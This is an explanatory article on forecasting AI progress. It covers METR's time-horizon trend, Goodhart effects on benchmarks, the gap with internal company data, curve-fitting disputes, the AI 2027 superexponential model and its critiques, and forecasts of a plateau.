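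Investors were still willing to pay in late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently made a blockbuster stock market debut. AI companies also spend heavily on their own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one person would spend about $5.8 million over 250 working days. This spending could pay for itself if the agents speed up research enough, but it also raises the revenue the company eventually needs.

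METR's graph has become part of the debate about whether AI is a bubble. Rogé Karma discussed it in The Atlantic, and some readers take it as evidence that the investment is sound. If the self-fulfilling account is right, their reasoning is partly circular, because they are justifying the spending with a trend that the spending sustains.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fall in spending would slow progress whether or not belief in the graph had been holding spending up. The order of events would be more informative. If models stopped improving and investors then left, results would have been driving belief. If a financial crisis cut off funding and progress slowed a year or two later, that would show that the pace depends on money, but not that the graph had attracted the money. The clearest test would be a loss of confidence in the graph while models kept improving. If funding then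 fell and progress slowed, that would show that belief in the graph had been helping to sustain the trend.

### Goodhart's law and the 2024 change of slope

METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and the leading models' time horizons were in that range for most of 2025. METR had published short descriptions of its tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a company could buy practice material on the same subjects. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

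Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a single skill could affect a model's measured horizon. It succeeded at about 60 percent of the tasks that take one to two hours but at none that take two to four hours, and METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have held back on training the model in cybersecurity because criminals could misuse that skill.

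None of this shows that any company trained its models for METR's graph. AI companies have commercial reasons to improve their models' programming and would probably have worked on it without the graph. But the effect on the graph could be much the same as if they had trained for it, because METR measures the skills that companies work on hardest.

Joel Becker, a METR researcher and one of Whitfill's co-authors, suspects this explains part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR needs tasks that a program can score easily, and so does reinforcement learning. METR's most informative tasks for evaluating a new model have therefore come to resemble those companies train on. Becker thinks the measured progress is real but covers a narrowing share of work, and that a more representative set of tasks would give a shallower line.

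He adds that METR's harder tasks may favour AI, since some let a model check its score any number of times. The bend could also be luck, because METR had only about 20 useful data points, but this becomes less plausible as more models land on the steeper line. Epoch AI found that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits Becker's main explanation.

A simple model shows why practice in one field may not help much in another. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, and an AI model fails each step with probability $\lambda$. It completes the whole task with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$, which falls to one half when

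$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}.$$

A model that fails 2% of steps has a 50% horizon of about 34 steps. If training cuts the failure rate to 1%, the horizon doubles to about 69 steps. Training on programming makes a model less likely to fail at programming steps and at general ones such as checking its own work, but it may do little for steps specific to another field, such as negotiation. The gain in another field depends on how many steps it shares with programming.

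### Whether gains carry over to other work

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR compared time horizons across several fields. Models were far weaker at some kinds of work than at others. For example, they were much worse at operating a computer by looking at its screen than at programming. But the horizons grew at similar rates. When two quantities double equally fast, a constant ratio between them amounts to a constant delay. If the horizon in the weaker field is $k$ times shorter and both double every $T$ months, the weaker field is behind by

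$$T\log_2 k \text{ months}.$$

With a 32-fold gap and a four-month doubling time, the delay is 20 months.

Similar slopes are evidence against the strongest version of the Goodhart argument, in which companies improve little except what benchmarks measure. But the comparison also relied on benchmarks, and companies may train for those too.

Work that no program can score is a harder test. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment, such as one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two verbal grades can't establish a growth rate, so we can't tell from them whether judgment is improving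 as fast as programming.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks like these, partly because they are difficult to quantify. Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks.

METR limits some of its conclusions accordingly. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. Its main test was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

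METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested whether a newer model makes people more productive. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was a realistic piece of research engineering, but a computer can easily time a program, so this was another verifiable task and the result is weak evidence about work that needs judgment.

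### Internal data from OpenAI and Google

The largest reported gap comes from work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares METR's trend with internal data from Google and from OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September report. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google's model and 33 times as long for OpenAI's.

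Performance within OpenAI was also uneven. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

Naam's critics object that he estimated METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's ECI. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, so a small error in an ECI score can change the estimated horizon by a large factor. This makes the exact ratios doubtful, although it would take a large error to produce a 33-fold gap by itself.

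Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's models now lead on the ECI. Such a lead could help explain Naam's largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare a 26.7-hour estimate for the leading models with the internal data. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's data with an estimate for its own model, so a lead by Anthropic can't explain them. Anthropic hasn't published comparable internal data, and its models might do better on real work too.

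Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or a necessary piece of information. If 15 percent of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to succeed at 80 percent overall. Under METR's formula, with the earlier example value of $\beta$ = 0.86, its 80% horizon would be one-fifth as long as if every task were possible. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon on real work.

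Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, lowering it by only about a third when they make up 15 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on research tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark-based 80% horizon of nearly nine hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually about five times as long as its 80% horizons, which implies a benchmark-based 50% horizon of about 44 hours. That is roughly 15 to 20 times the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks, so impossible tasks probably explain only part of the difference.

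Familiarity with the work could explain much of the rest. Newcomers to METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long to repair it as people who knew it. If the same ratio applies at OpenAI, and OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would need, a "two-hour" task there could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. That adjustment would shrink the gap at 50 percent to about fourfold, or remove it.

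None of these objections fully answers Naam's claim that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled after June. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's trend would grow only about 2.2 times in four months, so the gap from it could have tripled only if the internal horizon had shrunk. The gap from *AI 2027* could have tripled without such a decline, because that scenario's curve gets steeper.

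A widening gap would mean that agents were improving more slowly at real work, rather than trailing by a fixed number of months. But employees also give agents harder work as the models improve. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones, the internal horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability to do the old ones. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same set of past assignments.

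## The argument that the lines come from measurement and curve fitting

A time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the number of components on a chip, which can be counted directly. It depends on which tasks researchers choose, how long they think those tasks take people, and how they convert a model's passes and failures into minutes. If other reasonable choices would give a differently shaped line, its straightness may come partly from these choices rather than from steady causes or investors' expectations.

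### Whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in capability

METR's method treats a rise from three minutes to 30 as the same size of step as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. In the simpler of their two versions, model $j$ succeeds at a task of length $t$ with probability $p_j(t)$, where

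$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect assumes $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ be any smooth curve that never slopes downward and estimated its shape from the results.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task is not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one, and a model needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

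They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than METR's original method assumes. If attempts were independent, a model would always pass or always fail on about 60 percent of tasks, but the actual figure was 83 percent.

None of this changes the shape of the trend line much. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason why $f$ should stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has now. If it flattened again, horizons would rise sharply even if the models improved no faster than before.

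### Long tasks with few measured times

METR published its own cautions, by Thomas Kwa, in January 2026. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still trusted the long-run slope because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error of one or two doublings changes the slope over that range only slightly.

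The recent slope is less secure. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR consistently misjudged the length of the many long tasks it hadn't timed, it could also misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Suppose the true horizon doubles every seven months, or twice in 14 months. If METR measures short tasks correctly but overestimates the length of long ones threefold, the error adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings to the newest models' measured horizons. METR would then report 3.6 doublings in 14 months, a doubling time of 3.9 months.

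Errors of that size may be common. In a comment on Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that only about 60 percent of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, for some tasks that had both. But the errors would create a false acceleration only if they were mostly in one direction, and nobody has shown that they are.

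### Curves that agree about the past

Moss fitted four curves to the growth of models' ability. A straight line corresponds to steady exponential growth of the time horizon, a quadratic curve to accelerating growth, and a power law can bend either way. The fourth was an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but they gave very different average dates for reaching a given 50% horizon:

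| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely moved from the one Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it. The data did count against a power-law slowdown, since the fitted power-law curve bent upward.

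Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR's researchers replied that their method already accounts for most of this effect, and the statistician's own analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. A tenfold correction would delay Moss's dates by only one to two years. The choice of curve matters more, at least for distant milestones.

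### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the much broader claim that technology speeds up its own development, so that even the rate of exponential growth increases. He traced the computing power a dollar could buy through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and found that its doubling time had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by the end. When one technology reached its limits, he said, another took over. He expected the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as roughly 20,000 years at the year 2000's rate.

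In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extended the pattern back to the origin of life. He plotted milestones such as the first cells, language and the computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrank steadily towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen events to fit the curve, and that people divide recent history more finely than the distant past.

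Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a historian lists one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, like Kurzweil's. A historian who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have found progress accelerating towards that year. Kurzweil answered that 15 lists from different sources showed the same trend, but the people who compiled them all lived in the present, so they could share the same bias.

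His computing graph tracks a measurable quantity, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But the doubling time in that trend stopped shrinking. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch found in 2022 that the computing power per dollar of graphics processors had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006.

### AI 2027's superexponential curve

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a model of when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. One version of the model extends METR's 80% horizon. Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that he gave a 45 percent weight to exponential growth, 45 percent to superexponential growth and 10 percent to slower growth.

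In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less progress in compute and algorithms than the one before. If those inputs grow steadily, each doubling also takes 10 percent less time. When the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the last, the total time for all doublings is

$$T + dT + d^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-d}.$$

With the model's typical values of $T = 4.5$ months and $d = 0.9$, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the two main cases compare as follows, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research:

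| Months after April 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 20 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The curves differ by about a factor of two after 20 months, in December 2026, which is within METR's usual measurement error. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours, if the best models complete week-long tasks half the time and the usual fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons still holds. That estimate falls between the two curves and doesn't favour either.

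Lifland's main argument for the superexponential is that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. A time horizon is defined by how long tasks take people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential can't reach in finite time. He also thinks planning and correcting mistakes help with every part of a long project, so a model should need to learn less to go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks than to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

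Cotra suggests another reason horizons might suddenly lengthen. Most month-long software projects can be split into smaller pieces, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months.

These are reasonable arguments that growth will become superexponential at some point, but they don't establish when or how sharply. Lifland tried to estimate $d$ from his own experience of programming, without checking how his estimate would affect the forecast. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the forecast reaches infinity after 64 months using the first value and 15 months using the second. Kwa noted that in a later version of the model, changing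 $d$ alone moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the model had little support in theory or data. The formula $T/(1-d)$ doesn't contain the starting horizon, so the model would predict an infinite horizon on the same date even if AI could currently do only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds. The supposedly exponential case also grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a growing boost from AI-assisted research. Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves that matched METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months.

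When extended backwards, the model also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3 to 30 percent that one of the forecasters had estimated. A second version of the model was meant to build on scores from a test of AI research skills. titotal found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to those scores but then entered their own estimates of when AI would master the test.

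In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged that the backward extension had exposed a bug that alone had made the forecast nine months too early. After this and other corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

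They rejected the nanosecond objection, arguing that the doubling time depends on how capable the models are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a good defence of the formula, and it also means the curve can be checked against the past. Six doublings earlier, when the horizon was about 14 seconds, the doubling time should have been about 8.5 months.

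The AI Futures Project accepted that many curves fit the data, but argued that people have to plan for the future anyway and that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. It also agreed with titotal's advice to prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and added that such plans must allow for AI arriving soon.

They remained at least as confident in superexponential growth, and by August 2026 Lifland had raised its weight from 45 to 90 percent. They say the past data provide little evidence for it compared with their conceptual arguments, so anyone who finds those arguments weak has little reason to accept the higher figure.

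### How AI 2027 compares with results

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, and they later raised that to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, puts it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and how they are combined. The scenario was wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and public attention to AI grew much less than predicted on the survey chosen to measure it. In April, the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or too early to test.

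The authors' expected dates moved later and then earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's boost to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

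That would make the scenario's date look remarkably good, but it wouldn't show that the superexponential curve was right. By August the authors had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because they couldn't tell what horizon full automation requires or how sharply the trend should bend, and they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. The November revision relies on METR's judgment about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, a judgment nostalgebraist disputes.

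### Forecasts that progress would hit a wall

Other forecasters expected the lines to bend downward. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in *Nautilus*, that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law did. He also argued that they measure how well a model predicts text, not its understanding or truthfulness.

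Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped pioneer scaling, gave a more specific version. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he said pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

These were serious arguments, since each further cut in error takes more data and compute. But Sutskever expected researchers to find something else to scale, and reasoning models had already appeared that September. People who concluded from his remarks that AI in general was slowing down were wrong, since Epoch AI later dated the acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024. Even the narrower claim about pretraining looks doubtful now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published curves showing that loss kept falling. Marcus's point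 about truthfulness is harder to test with these measures, because a model can double its 50% horizon and still make confident mistakes.

Astral Codex Ten's example of a failed sigmoid came from a team at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in early 2026. The usual formula for such a curve explains why it is easy to predict a plateau too early:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + 2^{-(t-m)/T}} \approx K \cdot 2^{(t-m)/T} \quad \text{when } t \text{ is well before } m.$$

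Here $K$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the midpoint and $T$ is the early doubling time. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by $T$ leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. Until growth clearly slows, no one can tell from the data whether the ceiling is 20 hours or 20,000. A few disappointing models in a row can also look like the start of a plateau. The next model's result ruled out the Wharton team's ceiling but not a higher one.

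Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most forecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, progress sped up during those 18 months, which would have made anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more accurate.

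### Testing curves on data they had not seen

A curve with more adjustable parts can always fit past results more closely, so predicting later results is a fairer test. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves this way. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more result and repeated the steps. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

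A single straight line did worse than accelerating alternatives on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies had been training them.

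The result makes it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to METR's estimates of long tasks, because the index and the mathematics score don't depend on how long tasks take humans. It is also evidence against the view that progress was slowing by early 2026, at least in programming and mathematics. But none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test couldn't show whether progress will reach one.

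It also didn't settle how fast growth will be, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. If the pair is right, developers switched once to a faster method and the doubling time should now stay constant. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and Epoch AI's data up to April 2026 couldn't rule that out.
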